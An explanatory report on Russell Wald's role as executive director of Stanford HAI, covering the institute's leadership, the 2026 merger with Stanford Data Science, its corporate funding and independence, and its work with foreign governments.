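# Russell Wald as executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

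## Who is Russell Wald, and what does he run at Stanford HAI?

Russell Wald is the executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research, teaching and policy institute at Stanford University in California. He holds the senior staff post and runs the institute's operations, while professors lead its academic work. A group of faculty co-directors shared that role until May 2026, when the computer scientist James Landay became the sole faculty director. Wald's background is in government relations, and he built HAI's policy arm before taking charge of the rest of its staff.

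### The institute

Four Stanford academics founded HAI in 2019. Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist who helped create ImageNet, the database of labelled images that many researchers credit with setting off modern deep learning. John Etchemendy is a philosopher and former Stanford provost. Landay studies how people and computers interact, and Chris Manning works on language and computing. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), their premise was that Stanford could help develop AI and also lead the discussion of what it means to be human once machines are intelligent.

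Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the institute's mission as advancing AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition". This is broad, though the word "human-centered" narrows it a little. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), every research initiative must fit at least one of three themes: AI's effects on people and society, AI that augments human abilities, and machine intelligence inspired by human intelligence.

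Most of the academics affiliated with HAI are based elsewhere in the university. In 2024 the institute counted more than 220 fellows and affiliated faculty across Stanford's seven schools. It reaches them largely through research grants, which totaled about $10.4 million in the 2023–24 academic year. Seed grants fund speculative early work. The larger Hoffman-Yee grants gave six teams an initial $500,000 each that year, and a third program provides credits for commercial cloud computing.

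The policy team turns Stanford research into briefs for legislators and regulators, responds to the US government's requests for comment, and trains officials. The education programs include graduate fellowships, student groups, undergraduate courses, a summer camp for school pupils, and programs for executives. Companies in the industry programs pay a yearly fee for access to faculty, students and research projects. Most outsiders probably know HAI for its AI Index, an annual statistical report on AI research, investment, policy and public opinion. The 2025 edition drew 440 news stories in its first week.

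The institute also includes two research centers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson launched the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in 2020. The computer scientist Percy Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which started in 2021 and studies the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

### From government relations to executive director

Wald has a degree in political science and global studies from UCLA and held several jobs at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council before he came to Stanford. According to an older Stanford Law School biography, in his early years at the university he was special assistant to the security scholars Amy Zegart and Ashton Carter, and program manager for national security affairs at the Hoover Institution, Stanford's public policy research center. There he led the Stanford Congressional Cyber Boot Camp, and in 2015 he ran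 the official program when Carter, by then US Secretary of Defense, came back to speak.

From 2016 to 2020 he led Hoover's government relations, covering national security, cyber and technology policy. In 2020 he moved to HAI, where he was the first director of policy, according to *Russell Wald*, a profile from George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow. He then became HAI's managing director for policy and society.

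HAI's later biographies place both policy jobs between 2020 and 2022. But Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), published in March 2023, still lists Wald as managing director, and HAI did not announce his next post until that autumn. The end date in the biographies is probably imprecise, though he may have taken on wider duties some time before they were announced.

Stanford HAI (2023) named Wald deputy director on 7 November and, in the same notice, named his former superior Zegart a faculty associate director. Wald had previously run only one part of the institute, but the new job gave him oversight of research, education, policy, corporate programs and administration.

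Wald's promotion to executive director is harder to date. Audible's *Russell Wald (HAI)* (2024), the listing for a podcast episode, described him as deputy director on 30 July 2024. A copy of his Singapore FinTech Festival speaker page, archived on 24 October 2024, lists him as executive director. The promotion therefore happened between those dates, or a little earlier if the episode was released some time after it was recorded. HAI published a news item about his appointment as deputy director but seems to have published nothing similar about his promotion to executive director.

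### What he runs and what the faculty keep

Wald's duties barely changed when he became executive director. As deputy director, according to Milken Institute's *Russell Wald*, he oversaw research, education, communications, administration, industry programs and the "policy and society hub". The Singapore biography adds finance. HAI's 2024 report, which also lists him as executive director, leaves finance out, so the biography may just describe the same duties more fully. Either way, he oversaw nearly the whole staff side from late 2023.

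The staff leadership in Stanford HAI's 2024–25 report matches the list fairly well. It includes directors for policy and society, finance and administration, media and communications, and industry programs, along with a managing director of programs and external engagement and a chief of staff. The Digital Economy Lab has its own executive director, Christie Ko, who leads it with Brynjolfsson.

Wald "oversees research" in the sense that he is responsible for the work of HAI's research staff, who fund projects, organise workshops and produce the AI Index. Choosing which science to back is a separate process, and each grant proposal goes through several rounds of faculty review. These include an Ethics and Society Review, in which reviewers consider the harm a project might do to society before HAI releases any money. In an evaluation of that review, 58% of the researchers felt that it had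 influenced the design of their project. During these years Landay also held the title of faculty director of research.

Appointments seem to work similarly, although HAI does not say who makes the final decision. Russ Altman, a professor, helped organise the recruitment of several senior fellows in 2023–24. The institute's junior faculty fellows tend to hold joint posts in fields such as psychology, medicine or education, which require a department that wants to appoint them. A staff director probably could not decide any of these appointments alone.

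Wald shares the work of setting HAI's strategy. The institute says he works with the co-directors and faculty leaders to shape its "strategic vision", but it describes its faculty associate directors in much the same way, as helping to manage its strategic direction. HAI had three co-directors and six associate directors in 2024–25, so Wald was one of about ten people involved in strategy. An advisory council of outsiders, which the investor Reid Hoffman chaired in 2024, also offered advice.

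Wald's work crosses the line between staff and faculty in two ways. He sits on the AI Index steering committee, so he has some say over the content of HAI's best-known publication. His staff page, Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald*, also lists him on the team of a seed grant project about how AI-driven media platforms feed addictive consumption. His own staff administer that grant scheme, though faculty do the reviewing.

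### Two reorganisations

HAI's structure has changed twice since Wald became executive director. In February 2025, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory became a joint laboratory of HAI and the Computer Science Department, with Carlos Guestrin, a professor of computer science, as its new director. HAI and the department announced the change together (Stanford HAI, *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab*, 2025). The computer scientist John McCarthy founded the lab in 1963 (Stanford HAI, 2025), and it had been part of Stanford's technical AI work for more than half a century before HAI existed.

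The lab and HAI were probably already closer in practice than the announcement suggests, since Manning had been running the lab while serving as an associate director of HAI. Still, the change gave HAI, which mostly funds other people's research and brings researchers together, a formal stake in a lab that builds AI systems. It also brought three more companies into HAI's industry programs.

The second, much larger reorganisation came on 4 May 2026, when Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, a university-wide initiative that the mathematician and statistician Emmanuel Candès had launched and led. The combined body kept the HAI name. HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, its industry affiliate program and a record of $60 million in grants. Stanford Data Science brought research centers in fields such as astrophysics and sustainability, a fellowship scheme for young researchers,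 and Marlowe, a high-performance computing cluster.

Landay gave the reasons in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026). He argued that work on healthcare delivery or the formation of the cosmos needs large, often sensitive datasets and the ability to apply machine learning at scale, and that neither organisation had all of that. He also wants to move from the traditional five-person lab to teams of 20 to 30, in which professors and students work alongside research engineers, data scientists, program managers and designers. If HAI builds such teams, many of their members will presumably be professional staff, and the operational side of the institute will matter more.

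The merger also made Landay the sole director, so Wald now worked with one director instead of three co-directors. Li kept the title of founding director and took a new post advising Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. She and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, now co-chair the advisory council. Hennessy says the council's job is to give an outside view and help find the resources the institute needs. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and advisor, and Candès became an associate director responsible for computing.

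### How much of HAI's direction is his

The public evidence suggests that Wald deserves a good deal of credit for HAI's policy work but little for its academic direction. HAI credits him with establishing its policy and society initiative and creating its congressional boot camp, a short course at Stanford for the staff of US legislators. The boot camp claim is credible because he had led a similar program on cyber issues at Hoover years earlier. HAI launched its boot camp in 2022, and more than 75 congressional staffers had attended by summer 2024.

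Even within policy, some of the largest ideas came from other people. HAI first proposed a National AI Research Resource, a US programme to give academic researchers publicly funded computing power and data, in March 2019, the year before Wald arrived. HAI credits the research of Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, with turning the concept into a proposal before Congress. Wald co-wrote papers on the idea and then promoted it. Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools*, from November 2024, describes him going round Washington, arguing that the programme matters to national security because it would train the next generation of AI researchers.

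Press coverage shows a similar division. In *The Stanford Daily*'s retrospective on HAI's first five years, *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay spoke for the institute on research and industry as well as policy, and the article does not mention Wald. Reporters turn to Wald for comment on regulation and the AI Index. The National Security Institute lists his appearances, including Bloomberg on California's AI safety bill in August 2024 and Fox News on China's progress in April 2026.

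In the leadership letter of the 2024–25 report, Wald, Li, Landay and Etchemendy promised a merger with Stanford Data Science, which they described as the most significant structural change since HAI's founding. Wald was also one of eight signatories, including Landay, Li and the economist Guido Imbens, of a December 2025 submission to the White House science office that called for federal support of "team science", the same idea Landay later used to explain the merger. Neither document shows whose idea the merger was, but together they show that Wald belonged to the group making the case for it.

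Wald's name does not appear in the merger announcement or the leadership interview. Imbens led the transition team with Landay and Li. Landay credited the vision behind the merger to Candès, Etchemendy, Imbens, Li and Hennessy, and thanked the staff of the two organisations collectively. Wald's absence is weak evidence about his role, since universities tend to put professors in their announcements and leave administrators out. As executive director, he is the obvious candidate to have combined the two organisations' staff, programmes and accounts, but that is a guess, and it would credit him only with carrying out the decision to merge, not with making it. HAI's website still listed him as executive director on 17 November 2026, six months into the merged institute.

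## Who pays for Stanford HAI, and is it independent of them?

Private donors and companies pay for most of HAI, though the institute does not publish how much comes from each. It promises that no funder sets its research agenda. Companies can pay to direct some of its research toward their own problems, but nothing on the public record shows a company dictating HAI's findings. The staff who sell memberships to companies work under Wald.

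### Where the money comes from

In fiscal 2025, which ended in August 2025, Stanford HAI took in $36.2 million and spent $34.5 million. More than four-fifths of the income was recorded as "gifts and other income". Very little came from sponsored research, meaning grants and contracts for particular projects. The table compares fiscal 2025 with fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
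|---|---|---|
| Gifts and other income | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| Endowment payouts | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Sponsored research | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| **Total income** | **39.1** | **36.2** |
| Research | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Operations | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Community and programs | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Faculty fellows and research scholars | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| **Total spending** | **30.7** | **34.5** |

HAI's surplus shrank from $8.4 million to $1.7 million in a year, leaving it much less room to lose a large donor. Endowment money is the safest kind for an institute's independence, because the donor has already given it and cannot threaten to withhold it. Endowment money covered about 13% of HAI's spending in 2025.

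HAI does not separate company money from private gifts in these accounts. Among the year's highlights, it appears to report that it secured $22 million through its industry programs. This reading fits the only other sum of that size on the page, $12.8 million, which matches what HAI gave to researchers. If all $22 million arrived in fiscal 2025, companies supplied about 61% of HAI's income. That share is probably too high, since "secured" could include pledges for later years. Still, companies are clearly a major source of HAI's money and may be the largest.

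Stanford HAI relied heavily on gifts before Wald took charge. Its *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) put gifts at 84% of a $17.8 million income, almost the same proportion as in 2025. In its 2025–26 budget, Stanford University as a whole expected only 7% of its funds to come from expendable gifts and 16% from sponsored research. Part of the difference is probably bookkeeping, because professors affiliated with HAI can hold their government grants in their own departments.

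Some of the biggest individual donors also advise the institute. Reid Hoffman, who chaired the advisory council in 2024, pays for the Hoffman-Yee grants with Michelle Yee. Steve Denning, a vice chair that year, supported the early seed grants with Roberta Denning, and the co-directors' titles included the Denning name. Dalio Philanthropies later took over the seed grants. The council is advisory and faculty review the grant proposals, so a seat on the council does not let a donor choose which proposals are funded.

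HAI's three grant programs gave out $5.7 million in fiscal 2025, down from $10.1 million in fiscal 2024 (excluding $300,000 in separate partnership grants that year). Hoffman-Yee grants fell by half, to $3 million, and cloud credits fell from $1.8 million to less than $0.4 million. Hoffman-Yee grants have since risen slightly, to $3.5 million for seven teams in November 2026.

Yet HAI says it distributed more than $12.8 million to Stanford researchers in 2024–25, so about $7 million reached them outside the three grant programs. HAI does not break this sum down, but its industry affiliate program funded more than 50 new projects that year and presumably accounts for a good part of it. If so, company-backed projects now matter much more to HAI's research than they did when the grant competitions were at their peak.

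### What a company gets for its fee

The affiliate program began in December 2022, although HAI already had corporate members, including IBM and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Companies pay a yearly fee, and at the more expensive levels HAI credits part of it to a "wallet" that the company can direct to research or activities that match its priorities. *Industry*, Stanford HAI's page for prospective members, lists the current levels. Its *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* and founding membership brochure describe the older terms.

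| Membership | Fee | Yearly wallet | Share the company can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, 2026 | $1 million a year | $550,000 | 55% |
| Impact, 2026 | $350,000 a year | $200,000 | 57% |
| Ecosystem, 2026 | $75,000 a year | None | 0% |
| Corporate affiliate, 2022 | $1 million a year | $400,000 | 40% |
| Founding member | $5 million | $1,155,000 | 23% or 69%, depending on the fee period |

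It is unclear whether founding members pay $5 million a year or $5 million in total. HAI calls the founding tier a "$5M annual membership" and gives its duration as three years. Taken literally, that means a founding member pays $15 million over the term and directs 23% of it, which would be an oddly poor deal compared with the Strategic tier, where a company gets nearly half the wallet for a fifth of the fee. If the $5 million covers all three years, which makes more financial sense but fits the wording less well, the company directs 69%.

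A company that pays for the $1 million membership can now direct 55% of its fee, up from 40%, which leaves HAI with $450,000 for general use instead of $600,000. The general share is arguably better for HAI's independence, since the company has no say in how HAI spends it.

A Strategic member can fund the research of particular professors. It can also send a visiting scholar to Stanford, or pay for a PhD student to work with a mentor from the company under a faculty adviser. An Impact member supports broader research themes. An Ecosystem member mostly gets invitations to an annual conference, executive breakfasts and a startup series, and it can nominate speakers.

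Under the 2022 terms, companies bought research in "tokens" of $85,000 each. HAI told them they could choose projects that fitted their "priorities and corporate agendas". Members also got opportunities to learn about the policy landscape and engage with HAI's policy team. Wald had built that team, which also advises legislators on how to regulate AI. The late-2026 list of member benefits does not include this benefit.

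By 2024 Stanford HAI was calling its corporate affiliate program the largest affiliate program at Stanford. American Express, the Hanwha Group, LVMH, PwC and SAP joined in the year to August 2024, and the insurer AXA joined that December (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2024, *AXA joins the Stanford HAI Corporate Affiliate Program*). Accenture is also a member, and HAI has taught executive courses abroad for its clients. Most of these companies buy and use AI rather than build frontier models, so HAI only partly fits the usual picture of a few AI labs funding their own critics. Google fits that picture better, since it has been a founding member and Google Cloud has donated computing credits, as has Microsoft Azure.

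Companies seem to want practical help. In the founding-member brochure, a Wells Fargo executive credits the program with helping the bank "reach a better product market fit". An earlier version of the brochure from Stanford HAI advertises "a measurable return on contribution".

The research HAI lists under its industry programs reflects this to a degree. Markus Pelger, who works on financial engineering, received support for a method of finding trading patterns across assets and for a paper on statistical arbitrage. Percy Liang's center added financial tasks to HELM, its public test suite for language models. Other projects were less obviously aimed at commercial sponsors, such as Michael Bernstein's simulations of human behavior and Diyi Yang's work on collaboration between people and AI agents. HAI says research tokens from the program helped drive Yang's work. None of this is bad research,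 and a language model that banks use should be tested on finance. But HAI would probably support less work on trading if financial companies were not paying members.

### The Google DeepMind challenge

HAI can work closely with its partners. In August 2025, it and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched a competition for research on how AI will change teamwork inside organisations. More than 200 teams from 156 universities entered. The judges reviewed the proposals double-blind, then invited 13 teams to pitch, according to Stanford HAI's *Researchers Worldwide Compete to Shape the Future of AI in Organizations* (2026).

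Amir Goldberg and Yankai Wang of Stanford's business school won the $100,000 prize. They plan to train a model on sequences of workplace actions, such as emails, meetings and document edits, to learn which ones help a team coordinate. They can run the study in Google DeepMind's own offices, and the company will supply computing time, engineers and mentors.

Google DeepMind had considerable influence over the result of Stanford HAI's *AI for Organizations Grand Challenge*. Six of the twelve named judges worked for the company and the other six were academics, so neither group could outvote the other. Double-blind review makes simple favoritism unlikely in the first round, but it doesn't affect the choice of topic, which suited a company that sells AI to workplaces and wants to know how to use it.

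The day after the winners' conference, Stanford HAI launched an AI and Organizations Lab with money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm (Stanford HAI, 2026). Melissa Valentine, who had helped run the competition, became its director, and Goldberg joined the core faculty.

In the guidance for companies in Stanford HAI's *Research*, the new lab says it cannot accept payment when it conducts research with a company. Its partners instead receive early access to findings, "before they become common industry knowledge". The rule keeps the lab from selling studies to their subjects, but Google's position is still awkward because one part of the company pays for the lab and another will host, equip and provide the subjects for a study by one of the lab's professors. HAI may well regard a philanthropic gift to a lab as separate from payment for a study. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether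 the lab would publish an unflattering account of work at Google DeepMind, and the published study will be the best test.

### Does this break the 2019 pledge?

HAI made its main promise of independence in October 2019, seven months after its launch. In *On Independence and Influence*, John Etchemendy wrote, "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." He said HAI would make its own decisions about hiring, events and policy recommendations, and referred readers to a separate fundraising policy for details. He also said HAI was seeking federal research funding, corporate research grants, and money from foundations, individuals and corporate philanthropy, so that it would not depend on any one source.

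HAI now sounds rather different when it addresses companies. On its industry page, it says strategic members "help shape the problems that keep academic work grounded" and are part of the research, "not just an audience for it".

The promise about dissemination is fairly credible. HAI says it will share the results of its interactions with any member with all members and the public, and it intends to release any software as open source. A company that pays for a project therefore cannot expect to own or suppress the results, though it can get "early visibility" into them, which is a commercial advantage.

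Stanford's rules on gifts support the promise about outcomes. Stanford University's *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), a standard letter, requires donors to accept that a gift gives them no "real or perceived influence" over the content or results of research. However, the letter covers gifts, and it isn't clear that a company paying for a membership with a list of benefits is making one. HAI's published work is more reassuring. In 2023, its Center for Research on Foundation Models graded ten leading AI developers, including Google, on transparency and publicly criticised the results. HAI researchers also contributed to the report that California's legislators drew on for SB 53, the state's first significant law on frontier AI. HAI would probably have done neither if it had sold its conclusions to technology companies.

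The promise about the agenda is harder to reconcile with the wallets. If a company can choose which professor's work its $550,000 supports, it has some influence over what Stanford studies. The best defense is that Stanford makes the final decision on what companies propose. In *AI Affiliates Program*, from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is now partly HAI's, a member may ask for its additional money to go to a research area or a named professor, but the program's director decides how to use it. HAI's own program falls under the same university policies on affiliates. A professor can also turn a project down.

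That is a real safeguard against a company commissioning a study, but a weak one against research drifting toward members' interests, because a professor who needs money has a strong incentive to propose something a member will like. HAI requires faculty and ethics reviews for its grants, and it says in its donor brochure, *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*, that its ethics panel assesses "all funding proposals". The membership terms do not mention such a review for projects that companies pay for from their wallets.

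So the pledge is true if it means that no company controls HAI's research program as a whole, but it is not quite true of individual projects. HAI could largely settle the question by publishing how much of its research money comes from wallets and which company supported each project.

### The critics

Students made the most direct early case against HAI's funding. In a 2020 column for the student publication Stanford Politics, Matthew Frank argued that technology companies were paying for the research that ought to hold them to account. He cited a finding that more than half of the tenure-track AI faculty who disclosed their funding at four prominent universities, including Stanford, had received some from large technology companies. The finding apparently came from a study that year by Abdalla and Abdalla.

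Frank worried about the questions that researchers choose as well as the answers they reach. His example, from outside Stanford, was a Google-funded team at the Oxford Internet Institute that argued in 2017 that EU law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Other researchers disputed the argument and warned that Google's grant might have affected it.

The survey shows that company money is common, but not that it changes results. The Oxford case is suggestive, but legal scholars often disagree about new laws without Google funding. Frank did not identify any HAI research that a sponsor had altered. His point about topics is stronger, and it has become more relevant as the wallets have grown.

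He also complained that HAI claimed to be transparent while keeping private its exact funding sources and how much each company contributed. HAI now discloses some of this information. It posts its membership fees and lists its members by level, so anyone can work out roughly what a given company pays. It still does not publish the total from each company or report corporate income separately in its accounts. Its private donors may also remain anonymous, since a university representative told The Stanford Review that Stanford does not disclose donors' names or gift details without their permission.

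Etchemendy's 2019 statement remains HAI's fullest answer to this kind of criticism. Besides promising independence, he argued that technology companies will do the most to determine how AI affects people, so HAI has to hear their views as well as those of their critics. This is a good reason to invite companies to a discussion, but a less convincing one for taking their money, because HAI could hear their views without it.

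### People from industry, and the AI Index

Companies can also influence HAI through its advisers and faculty. In 2020 its advisory council included Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and the chief technology officers of Microsoft and Facebook, though it also had a union leader, Mary Kay Henry. Some faculty have company ties too, such as Fei-Fei Li, who founded the AI company World Labs.

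Independence matters most for the AI Index, because governments and reporters treat it as a neutral source of statistics. The steering committee for its 2025 edition included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, along with academics and Wald. HAI also presented that edition's findings to industry leaders at JPMorganChase and held a workshop on them with Microsoft, LinkedIn and the Council on Foreign Relations.

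People from AI companies know things about the field that outsiders do not, and much of the Index compiles data that others can check. The risk is mostly in selection, because a committee decides which trends get a chapter and which benchmarks represent progress, and companies have a stake in both decisions. Wald's position adds to this risk because he sits on the committee while overseeing the staff who recruit companies as paying members, and HAI does not describe any formal separation between the two jobs.

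### Federal cuts

Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut federal support for university research. The direct effect on HAI's budget is limited, because sponsored research of every kind made up only 4% of its income in fiscal 2025. But that income fell by nearly half in a year, from $2.7 million to $1.4 million. HAI has not explained the drop, and the end of a single large grant could account for it.

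The indirect effect could be larger. HAI works mainly through professors whose labs elsewhere in Stanford rely on government grants. When those grants run out, an $85,000 token from a company becomes more attractive, and professors are less free to refuse a project that does not quite fit. Federal funding was also the first of the five sources on Etchemendy's list. Without it, HAI has to rely more on donors and companies, the kind of dependence he had hoped to avoid.

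Wald and the three co-directors wrote in the letter that opened HAI's 2024 report that academics needed deeper resources. They called for a collaborative lab "funded by philanthropy and government support", with no mention of companies. A year later the same four people signed a letter that listed "expanding industry partnerships" among HAI's achievements.

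## How does Stanford HAI work with foreign governments?

HAI mostly advises foreign governments and trains their officials. It doesn't seem to run a large joint project with any of them, although Wald helped propose one in 2022. Most of its foreign work is meetings, speeches, short courses and publications, and professors do most of the public speaking.

Stanford HAI says it engaged with more than 20 foreign governments and international organizations in 2024–25. The figure is hard to interpret because HAI counts governments and international organizations together and does not define "engaged", so a single meeting may count as much as a year of joint work.

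### The Multilateral AI Research Institute

In May 2022, when Wald was HAI's director of policy, he and seven co-authors published a plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). The idea came from a March 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body. Co-author Christie Lawrence had worked on that recommendation. The HAI paper added details about what the institute would do, who would pay for it and who would run it.

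In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues argued that democracies often promised to cooperate on AI but did too little technical research together. They wrote that researchers struggle to find suitable partners abroad. Foreign governments often don't know whom to approach in Washington, because dozens of US agencies conduct research, while countries such as Germany and South Korea give one agency the main responsibility. Even when two teams find each other, they may have very unequal access to data and compute, and their countries may have different rules on privacy and intellectual property.

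To show that joint research is worthwhile, the authors cited a Georgetown University analysis of publications from 2010 to 2019. International collaborations produced a higher share of highly cited papers, and papers involving four or more countries did best. This is only a correlation, and strong researchers probably attract more foreign co-authors. A better argument is that AI research needs expensive compute and varied data. A fair medical system, for example, needs data on patients from around the world. But countries could share computers and data without founding an institute.

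MAIRI would have had a laboratory at an American university and offered fellowships, workshops and remote participation. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US basic research, would have led the project. The US government would have paid the startup costs, and the other members would then have contributed money, hardware, datasets or staff on a sliding scale. A governing body of member states would have set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would have chosen the projects.

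Members would also agree in advance on data sharing, intellectual property and research security, so that new projects could start without renegotiating them. This is arguably the paper's most useful idea, and governments could adopt it without the rest.

The authors compared three ways to set the institute up:

| Model | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NSF cooperative agreement | Quick to start, flexible, and usually unclassified, so open to foreign researchers | Small budgets: NSF's AI institutes got up to $4 million a year each |
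| Federally funded research center | Large, stable funding | Slow to establish, and its main client is always the US government |
| Binational endowment, like those the US shares with Israel | Low overheads and easy for foreign governments to join | Income can fall behind research costs |

They chose the NSF agreement, and suggested that a mature MAIRI might later become a federally funded center.

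The paper named nine countries that the United States already worked closely with. Four were European (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy), and the others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. It stated that the list was not a recommendation, but it firmly favored founding members that shared the institute's values, even if other countries had more to offer a particular project.

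They also wanted a host university with multidisciplinary research experience and facilities ready for immediate use. They did not nominate Stanford, but the description fits HAI very well, so the institute may have stood to benefit from its own proposal.

The plan won support from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. In its first-year report (NAIAC, 2023), the committee cited the HAI paper and urged the NSF and the State Department to establish MAIRI. It asked Congress for at least $60 million over five years, three times the most that one of the NSF's AI institutes could receive. It also listed the same nine countries as founding members and added collaboration with the European Union.

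This endorsement was not entirely independent. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Daniel Ho, one of Wald's co-authors, as a committee member. James Manyika and Jack Clark, who have both helped steer HAI's AI Index, were also members.

Congress then took up a much weaker version. In April 2024, senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which directed the NSF to support "bilateral and multilateral collaborations" in AI research. A summary on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) traced the bill's section on research collaboration to a NAIAC recommendation, presumably the one on MAIRI. But the section did not mention MAIRI, and it directed the NSF to build on its existing programs.

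A later version of the bill in the U.S. Congress dropped the section, and the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which four senators introduced that February, also omits it. Both keep a section on forming international coalitions to align AI standards. There is no sign that anyone set up MAIRI. HAI's proposal for a domestic research resource got further, since the NSF launched a pilot.

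### Meetings, summits and the Security Council

Wald's clearest contact with a foreign leader came in 2025, when he, Li and Landay met Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore. Stanford HAI says they discussed human-centered AI "from innovation to governance and global collaboration", but does not report any agreement.

HAI was unusually active in Singapore that year. In May, HAI professors Yejin Choi, Jiajun Wu and Sanmi Koyejo spoke at the Asia TechX summit there, and the institute held a workshop on AI and cultural values with AI Singapore, the country's national AI program. In July it taught a course for executives. The meeting with Wong may have helped with some of this work, but HAI does not say that it did.

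Wald also went to Paris in February 2025 for the week of the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Li gave the keynote address. Wald joined other events and discussions that week, as did Erik Brynjolfsson, the political scientist Rob Reich and Riana Pfefferkorn, an HAI policy fellow. Wald represented the institute there, but HAI does not say which events he attended or whether he spoke, so it is unclear whether he influenced the summit.

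Faculty members made the most prominent appearances. Li briefed the United Nations Security Council in December 2024. Choi did so in September 2025 and called on scientists and policymakers to rethink how they build AI so that it benefits all of humanity. The Council has no duty to act on such briefings. HAI does not mention Wald in connection with either briefing.

In June 2025 the economist Susan Athey chaired a discussion with Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice president of the European Commission, about Europe's future in AI. HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models probably had more effect on European policy. HAI says the center directly influenced the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the law, and the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI, which the British government published. The center's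 researchers deserve the credit for this influence. Both documents matter more than most meetings because regulators and officials use them in their work.

### Who takes the courses?

HAI reaches foreign officials most widely through a free online course, *AI Fundamentals for Public Servants*, which it offers with Apolitical, a learning platform for government staff. The course covers AI's risks, regulation, ethics and possible future directions. In 2024–25, 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries took it.

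That averages about 15 people per country, so the course can't have changed the general level of knowledge in many governments. It could still matter in a small ministry where only two or three people work on AI. HAI reports how many people it educated but not what they learned or did afterward. In the same year, HAI trained several times as many American officials through a US government agency.

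By contrast, HAI's industry team ran the courses in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, and the students were clients of Accenture, a consulting firm and HAI member. HAI has not published the price or who paid it. Presumably Accenture paid HAI and treated the courses as a service to its clients, but the clients may have paid for their own places.

The Abu Dhabi course, called the UAE Foundation Model Scholar Program, took place in May 2025. HAI designed it for executives in the United Arab Emirates and taught them how to plan, staff and expand generative AI projects. Michael Bernstein introduced foundation models and AI agents, Landay taught human-centered AI, Diyi Yang covered the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel taught responsible AI. Industry practitioners presented case studies. Graduates received a joint certificate from Stanford and Accenture.

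Wald taught on the second course, in Singapore in July 2025, with Landay, Wu and Yang. HAI does not say what he taught, though policy would be the natural subject. This is the best example of Wald doing HAI's foreign work himself instead of overseeing it.

The teaching in Abu Dhabi only loosely counts as work with a government, however, because HAI describes the students as executives and does not name their employers. The state owns many of the largest companies in the Emirates, so some of the students may well have worked for it indirectly. A company with something to sell also chose who met Stanford's professors there, whereas any public servant with an internet connection can take the Apolitical course.

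### A ranking of countries and a paper on languages

HAI also publishes material for governments to use on their own. Its Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. The version launched in November 2024 uses 42 indicators in eight groups, covering subjects such as research, the economy, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. The tool combines them into a single score for each country, and users can change the weight of each part.

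The adjustable weights matter because a ranking like this has no correct formula. A government that cares about jobs would give private investment a heavy weight, and one that worries about safety might put more weight on research on responsible AI. Using totals rather than figures per person favors large countries over small, rich ones. The tool can measure only what countries record, so it probably misses a lot of AI use in places with poor statistics. Ministers are more likely to quote the overall rank, but the individual indicators are more useful.

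HAI also has relationships with some of the countries its tool scores, including Singapore and the UAE. The tool uses public data, which makes deliberate favoritism easy to catch. Wald has some responsibility for the tool because he sits on the AI Index steering committee.

The 2025 white paper *Mind the (Language) Gap* is about languages that have little digital text. Language models learn from text, so they tend to work worse for the people who speak these languages. According to Stanford HAI, the paper sets out ways to increase investment in these languages, involve their speakers and experts from several fields in development, and make data ownership fair. Without fair ownership, a company could collect a community's recordings and texts, build a product from them and give the community nothing. Wald was not one of the paper's authors.

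In spring 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also began testing an online platform for public deliberation with partners in Ghana and Washington, D.C. The lab wants to learn whether language models can help people with different views reach a consensus. Including Ghana helps test whether the platform works outside the United States, which it would need to do to be useful to other governments.

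### Partners with different values

In the May 2026 interview about HAI's merger, Landay said the institute had started some collaborations with foreign universities and was discussing others, in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. He did not name the universities. He told Stanford HAI that AI "for humanity" could not mean AI for North America or the West alone, and that he wanted to avoid "just exporting a Silicon Valley worldview".

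This is close to the opposite of the rule Wald and his co-authors proposed for MAIRI, which was to choose partners who shared American democratic values. Landay wants to work with centers in places where "values and cultures are different". He has a point, because HAI will not learn much about what other societies want from AI if it works only with people who already agree with it. But "values" can refer to how a society thinks about family or religion, or to whether its government may jail its critics. Landay doesn't distinguish between these meanings, and most people would want Stanford to be more accommodating about family and religion than about jailing critics.

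The UAE, where HAI has already taught, is a hard case. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties, and it was not among the nine countries in the 2022 paper, which warned that governments can use AI to watch and censor their people. An introductory course for executives, with a session on responsible AI, would do little to help a government do either. A research partnership would carry more risk, because it could pass on technical skills and would lend Stanford's name to the partner's work.

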